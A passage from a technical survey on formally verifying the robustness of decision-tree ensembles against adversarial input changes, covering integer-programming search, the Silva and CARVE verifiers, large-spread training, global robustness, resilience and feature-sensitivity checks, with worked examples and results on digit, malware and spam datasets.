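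The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that a stability proof for a box also covers every permitted rewrite of a program if the box contains the feature vectors of all the rewrites.

### Why checking each tree separately is not enough

Stability is harder to prove for ensembles, because trees that are individually unstable can form a stable ensemble. Suppose three trees vote on an input with a single feature x, and the attacker can move x anywhere in [4, 6]. Tree 1 votes + when x ≤ 5 and − otherwise. Tree 2 does the reverse, and tree 3 always votes +.

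| Values of x | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 6] as a whole | + or − | + or − | + | undecided |
| [4, 5] | + | − | + | + |
| (5, 6] | − | + | + | + |

A verifier that analyzes each tree separately on [4, 6] finds that trees 1 and 2 can each vote −. Two − votes would be a majority, so the verifier cannot certify the ensemble, even though no single value of x makes both trees vote −. Splitting the interval at 5 proves that the ensemble is stable, because each tree gives only one answer on each half and the majority is + on both.

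With more trees and features, the number of pieces can grow very quickly. If the box contains one threshold in each of 30 features, cutting at all of them produces 2³⁰ pieces, more than a billion.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no clever shortcut works for every ensemble, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and all of them must hold at once. The proof turns the formula into an ensemble that adds up scores:

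- Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if its value is above 0.5.
- Each clause becomes a tree. If there are n clauses, the one leaf where the clause is false has the score −n, and all the other leaves have the score 1.

If every clause is true, the total score is n. If even one is false, the total is at most (n − 1) − n = −1. The score is therefore positive only when the whole formula is true. If an input x has a negative score and the attacker can change all of it, the ensemble is stable on x exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true, so a fast stability checker would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

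Finding an attack on a tree ensemble is therefore NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed attack quickly by running the ensemble on it, but an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the ensemble's size) exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* notes that later work extended the result to ensembles whose trees have only one test each. These results describe the worst case, and attacks may be easier to find on the ensembles that people train in practice.

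### Exact search by integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest input with a different prediction by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Engineers use such programs for scheduling and logistics, so powerful general solvers exist.

The program has a variable p for each test in the ensemble, which is 1 if the changed input passes the test and 0 if it fails. It also has a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf. The constraints keep these values consistent:

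- Tests on the same feature must agree. An input with x ≤ 5 also has x ≤ 8, so the variable for the first test cannot exceed the variable for the second.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and this leaf must match the results of the tests on the way to it.
- The total score must have the opposite sign from the score of the original input.

The solver then minimises the distance from x. The ensemble is stable if the smallest distance is greater than k or if no solution exists.

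In the three-tree example, trees 1 and 2 contain the same test, x ≤ 5, so they share one variable p. If a vote for + counts as 1 and a vote for − as −1, tree 1 contributes 2p − 1, tree 2 contributes 1 − 2p and tree 3 contributes 1. The sum is 1 whatever the value of p. An attack would need a negative sum, so no attack exists. The program accounts for the link between trees 1 and 2, which is lost when each tree is checked separately.

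Solvers usually work by branch and bound. They fix some variables, calculate a lower bound on the distance for all the solutions that remain, and discard the branch if this bound is no smaller than the distance of the best attack found so far. Kantchelian and colleagues computed the nearest attacks on an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, trained one after another so that each tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones. The ensemble distinguished handwritten twos from sixes. For some ensembles, though, the search takes far too long. When the team trained a second ensemble to resist attacks, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, the search for a single nearest attack was still running after a day on a six-core processor.

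They instead reported the best attack the solver had found after an hour. Such an attack gives an upper bound on r, so it does not prove that the ensemble is stable at any distance. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2021) presents Veritas, an algorithm that gives both a lower and an upper bound whenever the user stops it. An unfinished search can therefore still prove stability if the lower bound exceeds k.

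### Silva: coarse boxes first, finer ones where needed

Another approach starts with a rough answer and refines it only where necessary. Ranzato and Zanella adapted abstract interpretation, a technique that engineers have used since the 1970s to prove properties of software. The engineer runs a program on descriptions of sets, such as "x is between 4 and 6", instead of on individual values. A description may include extra values as long as it covers every real one, so whatever holds for the description also holds for every real value.

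The tool Silva represents a set of inputs as a box. It finds all the leaves that inputs in the box can reach in each tree, then adds up the lowest and highest scores each label could get across the trees. Suppose four labels have the score ranges [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third label always gets at least 5, which is more than the second or fourth can get, so only the first and third can win. This estimate can include labels that no input in the box gets, because it combines scores from different trees without checking that one input can produce them all.

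Silva starts with the box A(x) and compares the possible labels with the prediction for x. There are three cases:

- If the original prediction is the only label left, the ensemble is stable on this box.
- If the original prediction is not among the labels, every input in the box is a successful attack, and Silva returns the box as a counterexample.
- Otherwise, Silva takes the next tree and cuts the box along the boundaries of the leaves that it reaches.

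In the three-tree example, both labels are still possible after the first pass. Tree 1 then splits the box at 5, and after the second pass + is the only possible label in each half.

Once Silva has cut a box along every tree, all inputs in the same piece reach the same leaves and get the same scores. Ranzato and Zanella therefore prove that the method is sound and complete if A(x) is a box and each test compares one feature with a threshold. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. To find counterexamples early, Silva first examines the boxes that are most likely to contain one according to a rule of thumb.

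The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ranzato and Zanella trained random forests, whose trees are built independently, and checked them on all 10,000 test images. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Silva's time limit was one second per image.

| Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Stability | Total time |
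|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 0.8 s |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.4% | 28.8 s |
| 25 | 50 | 96.2% | 36.4% | 34.9 s |
| 50 | 5 | 85.4% | 24.2% | 811.9 s |
| 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 43.1% ± 1.5 | 874.1 s |
| 50 | 50 | 96.6% | 41.3% ± 1.4 | 826.1 s |

The "±" covers images for which Silva ran out of time, about 3% of the test set with 50 trees of depth 25. Silva proved that this forest was unstable on more than half of the images under a change of one brightness step, which no person would notice. Doubling the number of trees from 25 to 50 multiplied the checking time by about 30 at depth 25 and by more than 100 at depth 5.

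Boosted trees did much better on the same images. An ensemble of 50 boosted trees of depth 10 had an accuracy of 95.6% and a robustness of 94.0%, and Silva checked it in one second. A random forest of the same size had a robustness of 30.2% and took more than an hour. On Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors, random forests were generally more stable and faster to check. Ranzato and Zanella used different software to train the boosted trees for Sensorless, so the data alone may not explain the contrast.

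A few inputs can take far longer to check than the average. For 25 boosted trees of depth 7 on Sensorless, Silva checked 99.79% of the test inputs in under 30 seconds each, but one took almost 23 minutes. Silva was faster than VoTE, an earlier tool that splits boxes in a similar way. On 100 boosted trees for the digits, Silva took 147 seconds, compared with 974 for VoTE.

### Training forests that are easy to check

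The hardness result concerns arbitrary ensembles, so Calzavara and colleagues looked for a restricted kind that a computer can always check quickly, and then trained ensembles of that kind. They call this verifiable learning.

The trouble in the three-tree example came from two trees testing the same feature at the same threshold. An attack on tree 1 needs x above 5 and an attack on tree 2 needs x at or below 5, so the two attacks are incompatible. Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts by keeping the thresholds apart. An ensemble is large-spread for an attacker with maximum change k if:

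**any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart.**

The factor of 2 arises because, if an attacker could push a feature value x across either of two thresholds v and v′, both would lie within k of x and so be at most 2k apart. In a large-spread ensemble, the attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree. Attacks on different trees change different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

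The check is then simple for a majority-vote ensemble with an odd number of trees, m. If the ensemble classifies x correctly, the verifier finds the smallest successful attack on each tree with the single-tree method. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees can be attacked successfully, the majority vote stays correct. Otherwise, the verifier combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest attacks and tests whether their combined size is at most k.

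Suppose that an ensemble has five trees and k is 1. Three trees are open to attack, by changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 to one feature each, and the other two are not. The attacker needs all three. The result depends on the distance that limits the attacker:

| Distance | Combined size | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (largest change) | 0.6 | unstable |
| L₂ (straight-line distance) | √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) = 0.7 | unstable |
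| L₁ (sum of changes) | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1 | stable |

For N nodes and m trees, the running time grows as N + m log m, so doubling the size of the ensemble roughly doubles the time. The result also holds for L₀ attackers, but the condition is much stricter. Different trees must have no features in common, because an L₀ attacker can change a feature by any amount and no gap between thresholds is wide enough.

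Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees were enough to violate the condition, because the trees reused important features with the same thresholds. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, adds them one at a time to a new forest and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If it can't resolve a tree's conflicts, it discards the tree. It can also divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group, since trees that share no features never conflict.

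### What the restriction costs

Moving thresholds away from the values learned in training can make predictions worse. Calzavara and colleagues compared ordinary and large-spread forests, each with 101 trees and a maximum depth of 6. The table shows results for the strongest L∞ attacker they tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | large-spread | Robustness: ordinary | large-spread |
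|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam (spam web pages) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Accuracy on the digits did not fall, but the error rate on malware rose from 2% to 12%. The trade-off was even worse against the weakest attacker, where accuracy on malware fell from 0.98 to 0.89 while robustness rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. An ordinary forest of just 25 shallower trees reached an accuracy of 0.88, so the large-spread condition removed nearly all the benefit of a bigger forest.

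Calzavara and colleagues explain the loss by comparing the features the forests relied on. The ordinary malware detector gave much weight to a few numerical features. The large-spread detector used those less and relied more on features with few distinct values, where a small change cannot cross a threshold.

In return, checking became much faster. Their verifier, CARVE, took 129 seconds for the whole test set of digits and used 0.03 gigabytes of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest, used up to 64 gigabytes and left 190 images undecided. With ten minutes per image, Silva still left 166 undecided. Both the verifiers and the forests differed, so these figures reflect the benefit of the whole approach rather than of CARVE alone. CARVE can't check ordinary forests.

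### Boosted trees and the attacker's budget

Boosted ensembles add up scores instead of counting votes, so the attacker must also consider how much each change moves the score. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* illustrates this with the example tree, giving its leaves the scores 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The input (9.1, 0.1) gets 0.2. Raising x₂ by about 5 increases the score to 0.8, while raising x₁ by about 1 increases it only to 0.3. The first change has more effect, but the second leaves more of the budget for attacks on other trees.

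An L∞ attacker doesn't face this dilemma, because the limit applies to each feature separately and changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change another. In a large-spread ensemble, the worst attack moves the input to the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree. The verifier adds up the resulting score changes and checks whether the total crosses the decision threshold, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

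L₀, L₁ and L₂ attackers have to divide one budget among the trees, and the problem becomes NP-hard again even for large-spread ensembles. The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. Each number s gets a tree with its own feature, and the tree adds s to the score if that feature exceeds s and 0 otherwise. All features start just above 0, the L₁ attacker has a budget of 8, and the prediction changes if the score reaches 8. Raising the features for 3 and 5 just above those values uses slightly less than 8 of the budget and adds 3 + 5 = 8 to the score, so the attack succeeds. If the target, the budget and the required score are all 7 instead, no attack succeeds, because no selection of these numbers adds up to 7.

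In practice, the difficulty is often manageable. The verifier fills in a table with the greatest score change the attacker can get from the first i trees with a budget of q. An L₀ attacker's budget is the number of features that can change, which is usually small, so the table is small. For L₁ and L₂, the verifier must convert distances to whole numbers, and the table can become very large. It can save time by rounding distances down and the budget up. The verifier then sometimes flags a stable prediction as unstable, but it never misses an attack.

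Boosting also removed much of the loss in accuracy. Against L∞ attackers, large-spread boosted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones on clothing, digits and web spam. Against L₀ and L₁ attackers, accuracy fell by at most 0.03. On web spam, the boosted version reached an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the majority-vote version under the same conditions. The experiments did not include the malware dataset, where the earlier forests had lost the most accuracy, so it is unclear whether boosting would eliminate the loss there.

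For 500 images of clothing and the strongest L∞ attacker, checking time fell from 3,448 seconds with Silva to 4 seconds. On digits, Silva was already fast and in one case finished in 1 second, compared with 13 for the other method. Robustness was usually at least as high as in the ordinary ensembles, but on clothing it fell from 0.72 to 0.66 against the strongest L₁ attacker.

The researchers also tested a related property on two collections of Twitter spam. They chose features that a spammer can alter easily and required that the score move by no more than a fixed limit when any one of them changes by any amount. The verifier proved this for all 4,000 test accounts in 3 seconds and for all 63,401 test links in 12 seconds. Accuracy was at most 0.02 below that of ordinary boosted trees. Limiting the change in score does not by itself guarantee the same prediction, because a score close to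 the decision threshold can still cross it.

### Speed and scale in recent work

Ordinary ensembles still take a long time to check. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, applied Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program to random forests with up to 125 trees and a depth of up to 9. The checking time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. They also compared eight training methods on six datasets, including one on malware. Checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the time varied by a factor of about 100 depending on the training method.

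Boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than most random forests. This agrees with Silva's results on digits but not with those on Sensorless, so the type of ensemble alone does not determine how long a check takes. Gerlach and colleagues caution that their models differed in size because they tuned each one separately.

The two most efficient methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. This slows down developers who try many settings and want to measure the robustness of each resulting model. Gerlach and colleagues suggest using approximate verifiers or fewer test inputs while comparing settings.

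Integer programming is still the standard fallback for exact checks, for neural networks as well as trees. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies neural networks against L₀ attackers and passes the cases it cannot split further to Gurobi, the commercial solver that Kantchelian and colleagues also used. On the smallest network tested, replacing Gurobi with a specialised neural network verifier made the checks take ten times as long on average.

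Other recent work on tree ensembles covers more than a single given input. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) presents XCount, a tool that estimates how many inputs are sensitive in this way. XCount was faster than two exact methods and handled larger ensembles. Its error was mostly negligible where an exact count was available.

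## Can stability be proved for inputs nobody has tested?

Each proof in the previous section covers only one input x and its changed versions in A(x). A deployed detector mostly receives files that were not in any test set. Malware changes over time, and an attacker can write a new program instead of altering a known one, so a detector that is robust on most test inputs may do much worse later. For these reasons, *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) argues for global properties, which must hold for all possible inputs.

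The most obvious global property is stability everywhere, meaning g(z) = g(x) for every input x and every z in A(x). Whether a useful classifier can have this property depends on the kind of changes A(x) covers.

### Why closeness forces a single label

If an attacker can change every feature slightly, only a constant classifier is stable everywhere, because chains of small changes connect all inputs. For example, if an attack can change a feature by at most 1, (12, 7) must have the same label as (12, 8), which must have the same label as (12, 9). So (12, 7) and (12, 9) must share a label, even though no single attack can turn one into the other.

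This chain argument fails if the possible inputs form separate groups with gaps too wide for any attack to cross, because the classifier could then give each group its own label. But feature vectors of real numbers normally fill a connected space.

If no allowed change may alter a classifier's label, the classifier must give every file the same label, even when the changes can't be undone. Suppose an attacker can only add keywords to PDF files. Given any two files, the attacker can raise each keyword count in both to the larger of the two values. The files then have the same feature vector, so they must have had the same label from the start. One-sided stability is a weaker requirement, because added keywords may still change the label from "benign" to "malicious".

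Other kinds of change sort inputs into separate groups. If program P behaves like Q and Q behaves like R, then P behaves like R, so any number of behaviour-preserving changes will leave a program in the same group. A stable classifier must give every program in a group the same label, but it can label different groups differently. Loan applicants who differ only in sex also form groups, and a classifier that ignores sex is stable within each group but can still distinguish applicants by income.

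For malware, the groups only help if the feature mapping keeps them apart. If a harmless program and a malicious one have the same feature vector, the classifier has to give them the same label, and a stable classifier must then give that label to every program that behaves like either of them. A few such coincidences can force many groups to share one label.

When A(x) is the set of inputs close to x, a developer can avoid the chain argument by letting the classifier abstain near its boundaries or by claiming stability for only part of the input space.

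### Refusing to answer near a boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output, ⊥, which means that the classifier declines to give a label. Their definition is:

**F is globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, F gives both the same label or outputs ⊥ on at least one of them.**

Because the classifier can refuse to answer (⊥), a chain of neighbouring inputs no longer has to share one label. Three inputs in a row can get the outputs +1, ⊥ and −1, and each neighbouring pair still satisfies the definition. Regions with different labels must be separated by a band at least ε wide where the classifier always refuses.

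To decide when to refuse, Leino and colleagues use a limit on how steeply the network's scores can change. A neural network computes a score yᵢ for each label i and predicts the label j with the highest score. A Lipschitz constant Kᵢ is a number such that yᵢ never changes by more than Kᵢ per unit of distance between inputs. Within distance ε, the winning score can therefore fall by at most Kⱼε, and a rival can rise by at most Kᵢε. The network compares yⱼ with

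**y_⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε among the other labels i.**

If yⱼ is larger than y_⊥, no other label's score can overtake it within distance ε, so the network outputs its answer. Otherwise it outputs ⊥. For example, suppose two labels have scores of 5 and 3 and both constants are 1. For ε = 0.5, y_⊥ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, so the network outputs its answer. For ε = 1.5, y_⊥ is 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6, so it outputs ⊥.

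Checking that each answer stays the same within distance ε/2 is enough to make the classifier globally robust at distance ε. If two inputs at most ε apart got different labels, the point halfway between them would lie within ε/2 of both and would have to get both labels, which is impossible.

Multiplying together the most that each layer of the network can stretch a distance gives an upper limit on Kᵢ. This limit is the same for all inputs, so it can be computed once, and checking a new input then takes almost no extra computation. For ordinary networks, the limit is so large that they would return ⊥ too often to be useful. Leino and colleagues therefore treat ⊥ during training as a label that is never correct, so the network learns to avoid needless steepness. On handwritten digits, their network gave correct answers certified against changes of L₂ size up to 1.58 for 63% of test images.

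They also prove that using a single limit for all inputs need not mean certifying fewer of them. If separate local limits can certify a finite set of inputs, some classifier makes the same predictions on that set and can be certified there with one global limit. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it.

A network that always outputs ⊥ satisfies the definition, so any claim of global robustness has to include the share of answers that are both correct and certified. In malware detection, an attacker who cannot turn "malicious" into "benign" may still be able to turn it into ⊥, so a system that lets refused files through would remain open to evasion.

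### Resilience on the neighbours of test inputs

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and extend the claim of stability from test inputs to the inputs around them. They worry that measured robustness depends too much on which inputs are in the test set. They illustrate this with the example tree and two slightly different test sets of ten inputs each. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both, but its robustness is 0.7 on one and 0.4 on the other, because more inputs in the second set fall just inside an unstable area.

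They define a stricter property, resilience, using a set N(x) of neighbours that could have been in the test set in place of x:

**g is resilient on x if g is robust on x and stable on every z in N(x).**

N(x) represents chance variation in the input, and A(x) represents the attacker's changes. Suppose the attacker can change one feature of the example tree's input by up to 1, and N(x) contains all inputs whose features each differ from those of x by at most 0.5. The tree is stable on (12, 7) but not resilient there, because it is unstable on the neighbour (12, 7.5). It is resilient on (13, 5) if +1 is the correct label, because x₁ is still at least 11.5 and x₂ at most 6.5 after the worst attack on the worst neighbour.

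By the chain argument, if the attacker can move every feature a little in both directions, stability on all of N(x) forces all the neighbours to share the label of x. Against an L∞ attacker with limit δ, resilience with neighbours up to ε away is then the same as robustness against a limit of δ + ε, so a verifier such as Silva could check it with a larger box. Resilience differs more from ordinary robustness when some features vary by chance but the attacker cannot change them. Neighbours may then have different labels, as long as the attacker cannot change any neighbour's label.

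### Mapping the unstable regions

To check resilience, Calzavara and colleagues compute a map of the unstable parts of the input space from the trees alone, without any test data. For a single tree, the analysis works as follows:

1. Start at the root with a box that contains all possible inputs.
2. At each test, work out which inputs go left or right unchanged, and which ones the attacker can push across the threshold. For the pushed inputs, record where they started, where they end up and how much of the budget the attacker has spent.
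3. At the leaves, look for inputs that reach one label unchanged and another label after an attack.

For the example tree and an attacker who can change one feature by up to 1, the map has six regions:

| Starting region | Prediction | Change that flips it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10 and 4 < x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | raise x₂ above 5 |
| x₁ ≤ 10 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 6 | −1 | lower x₂ to 5 or less |
| 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 | −1 | raise x₁ above 10 |
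| 10 < x₁ ≤ 11 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | lower x₁ to 10 or less |
| x₁ > 10 and 7 < x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | raise x₂ above 8 |
| x₁ > 10 and 8 < x₂ ≤ 9 | −1 | lower x₂ to 8 or less |

The tree is stable on every input outside these regions, tested or not. Some of the regions are infinitely long, but they are narrow strips along the thresholds where the label changes. There is no strip along x₁ = 10 for x₂ up to 4, because both sides of the threshold predict +1.

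For an ensemble, the analysis starts from the unstable regions of all the individual trees, since the ensemble's prediction can't change unless at least one tree's does. It then compares the labels the ensemble could predict before and after each recorded attack. If only one label is possible and it is the same before and after, the region is stable and the analysis drops it. If no label is possible both before and after, the analysis keeps the region as unstable. Otherwise, it splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the comparison.

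In the three-tree example from the previous section, the attacker can push x across 5, which flips trees 1 and 2. The majority is + on both sides of 5, so the analysis drops the region and proves that the ensemble is stable everywhere.

The user can stop the analysis at any time and treat the undecided regions as unstable. The resulting map of unstable regions may include some stable inputs, but it never leaves out an unstable one. The user can also make an existing classifier abstain by replacing its prediction with ⊥ wherever the map shows possible instability. This gives global robustness in the sense of Leino and colleagues without new training.

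### How much robustness depends on the test set

Calzavara and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets, Diabetes, Breast Cancer and Cod-RNA, with an attacker who could change one feature. They made 100 new versions of each test set by replacing every input with a random neighbour, and measured how robust seven-tree forests were on each version.

On the Diabetes dataset, with neighbours up to 0.04 away in each feature, a standard forest's robustness ranged from 0.630 to 0.701 and its accuracy from 0.688 to 0.727. The test set contains only about 154 people, so the range in robustness amounts to a difference of 11 people. On Cod-RNA, which has about 12,000 test inputs, robustness still ranged from 0.650 to 0.686, while accuracy barely changed. Forests trained to resist attacks also varied.

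They then estimated lower and upper limits on resilience. The map gives the lower limit, because it may include regions that are stable. For the upper limit, they counted a test input as a failure if the classifier lacked robustness on at least one of its random neighbours. In an extended version from 2022, Calzavara and colleagues added part of the Sensorless dataset. The table shows results for single trees of depth 5, with neighbours up to 0.01 away for Cod-RNA and 0.03 for Sensorless.

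| Tree | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience: at least | at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-RNA, standard | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330 | 0.334 |
| Cod-RNA, trained to resist attacks | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Sensorless, standard | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.399 | 0.401 |

The standard Cod-RNA tree already had low robustness, and its resilience was lower by another tenth. The difference is more serious on Sensorless, where the tree classified every test input correctly and was robust on 93% of them, but more than half of these had a close neighbour on which an attack would succeed. A forest of nine trees did much better, with a robustness of 0.992 and a resilience of at least 0.905.

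Analysing a single tree took less than a second, even at depth 15, but forests took much longer. On Diabetes, nine trees of depth 3 took a few seconds and 17 trees took around 16 minutes, using 20 parallel threads. The estimates for 17 trees hardly improved after about 120 rounds, so stopping early lost little precision. These forests are tiny compared with those Silva checked for individual images, and the researchers report that early experiments with handwritten digits had scaling problems.

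Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that resilience still depends on the test set. Resilience covers only inputs near the tested ones, and a new family of malware may be far from all of them.

### Bounding the score instead of the label

Chen and colleagues do aim for guarantees that cover the whole input space, and they train classifiers to satisfy them. Most of their properties limit changes in the classifier's score F(x). A score of 0 or more means "malicious", and a lower score means "benign". They define five properties:

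| Property | What must hold for all inputs |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it |
| Stability | Changing one chosen feature by any amount moves the score by at most c |
| High confidence | Changing features that are cheap to alter cannot overturn a "malicious" verdict with a probability of at least 98% |
| Redundancy | Overturning such a verdict requires changing cheap features from several groups at once |
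| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to any features move the score by at most a fixed amount |

Their "stability" is the limit on score changes described in the previous section for Twitter spam, not stability of the label. It requires |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c whenever x and x′ differ only in the chosen feature. If F(x) > c, then F(x′) ≥ F(x) − c > 0, so the verdict remains "malicious". Likewise, if F(x) < −c, the verdict remains "benign". The label is therefore fixed whenever the score is more than c from the threshold, or more than mc if the attacker can change m such features.

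The chain argument does not apply to a limit on how much the score can change at each step, because small changes can add up. Along a chain of inputs, the score can fall from 5 to −5 over many permitted steps, and the label changes where the score crosses 0. Inputs with scores between −c and c play the same role as those that Leino and colleagues' network leaves unlabeled.

The value of c is hard to interpret without knowing how large the scores are. Dividing all scores by 100 would leave every label unchanged but make the largest change in score 100 times smaller. For the Twitter datasets, Chen and colleagues chose c = 8. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, a score of 8 corresponds to 99.97%, so this limit keeps only the most confident verdicts from changing. The high-confidence property is more demanding here, since a probability of 98% corresponds to a score of only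 3.9.

### Finding and repairing counterexamples

The classifier that Chen and colleagues train is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Tree ensembles are a special case with one rule per leaf. Training alternates between adding rules and repairing violations:

1. Add a new tree to the classifier to improve its accuracy.
2. Use an integer program to search for two inputs that together violate one of the properties.
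3. If the solver finds such a pair, add a constraint that rules out the violation, and retrain the classifier under all the constraints collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no such pair exists, then go back to step 1.

In one example, the classifier detects cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The developer requires that running more background processes never lower a page's suspicion score. The solver finds that a page with three processes gets a lower score than the same page with one. The new constraint requires the page with three to score at least as high as the page with one. It covers all pairs of inputs that activate the same two sets of rules, so one repair removes many violations.

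The integer program resembles the one by Kantchelian and colleagues but has two copies of every variable, one for each input of the pair, because neither input is given in advance. If training succeeds, the properties hold for every possible input. Training can also fail if the constraints contradict each other, although this did not happen in the experiments.

The experiments used three datasets: 4,000 websites for cryptojacking detection, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter. The researchers considered both price and technical difficulty when deciding which features an attacker can change cheaply. They collected 6,125 offers to sell Twitter accounts from an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, so the researchers treated name length as cheap to change only for names of five or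 more characters.

The table compares their classifiers with ordinary boosted trees on two of the datasets. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags. The redundancy property did not apply to cryptojacking, so "all properties" means four properties for that dataset and five for the Twitter accounts.

| Classifier | Cryptojacking: true positives | false positives | Twitter accounts: true positives | false positives |
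|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 100% | 0.3% | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Stability only | 100% | 0.3% | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| All properties | 100% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Enforcing stability alone barely reduced accuracy. Enforcing all the properties made false alarms about ten times as common for cryptojacking and let through an extra 5.4% of the spam accounts. Ordinary boosted trees took one minute to train, while the new classifiers took a median of 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for the Twitter accounts and three days for the links.

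The researchers also trained neural networks by repeatedly attacking them around the training inputs, a standard way to improve robustness near those inputs. They still found violations in all of these networks for the Twitter links and in most for the other two datasets, so the training did not give guarantees for all inputs.

Calzavara and colleagues object that stability over the whole input space is often too strict, because it nearly forbids the classifier from using any feature an attacker can change. They point out that only models trained for stability passed Chen and colleagues' test for it. The small loss from enforcing stability alone suggests that the requirement can be practical, but with c = 8 the classifier could still rely considerably on the cheap features.

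### Sensitivity to chosen features

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, study how to check whether an already trained ensemble is stable when only a chosen set of features, S, can change. They call an ensemble S-sensitive if two inputs that differ only in S get different labels. If an ensemble is not S-sensitive, an attacker cannot change the label of any input by altering only the features in S, however large the changes. S may contain features that a spammer can easily alter, or protected features such as sex.

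Some label changes matter more than others, so Ahmad and colleagues add a confidence gap p. They look for a pair of inputs in which one has a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. In one of their examples, with two trees and three features, changing the first feature from 6 to 8 moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which turns an almost certain "yes" into an almost certain "no". Changing another feature also flips the label of a different input, but its score moves only from −1.1 to 0.7.

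The problem is NP-hard even when S contains a single feature. Ahmad and colleagues proved this for trees of depth 3, and Varshney and colleagues extended it to trees with only one test each. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, like the proof about boosted trees in the previous section, and the same example illustrates it, with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. Each number gets its own yes-or-no feature and a tree that adds the number to the score if the feature is "yes". One more tree tests the chosen feature and adds −7.5 for "yes" and −8.5 for "no".

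If the selected numbers are 3 and 5, the total score is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the chosen feature, so the label changes. If they are 3 and 6, the score is 1.5 or 0.5, and the label stays the same. The ensemble is sensitive exactly when some selection adds up to 8, so a fast test for sensitivity would also solve subset sum.

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, translates the question into constraints on yes-or-no variables. It rounds the scores in the direction that makes violations easier to find, so if the solver finds none, the ensemble is certainly not sensitive at the chosen gap. A pair it reports, however, may fall slightly short of that gap. For 80 trees of depth 4 trained on Cod-RNA, SensPB needed 8.3 seconds per feature on average, compared with 346 seconds for Veritas, which has the harder task of searching for the largest possible difference in score. With 100 trees of depth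 8, SensPB took about 20 minutes on average and reached the one-hour limit for some features.

A violation somewhere in the input space may have little practical importance. In a handwritten-digit example from Varshney and colleagues, the two images that prove sensitivity are meaningless blobs. They therefore steer the search towards inputs that resemble the training data. The search then found an image of a 3 that the ensemble classified correctly, and a version with 20 changed pixels that still looked like a 3 but was labelled 8. Their tool, SViM, can handle up to 800 trees of depth 8. Restricting the search makes the examples more useful, but if it skips sparsely populated regions and finds nothing, sensitive inputs may still exist there. An attacker who can submit unusual inputs has no reason to avoid those regions.

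Developers can also judge how much a violation matters by using XCount, the tool from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, to count the sensitive regions and see whether the problem is rare or widespread.

### Glitches

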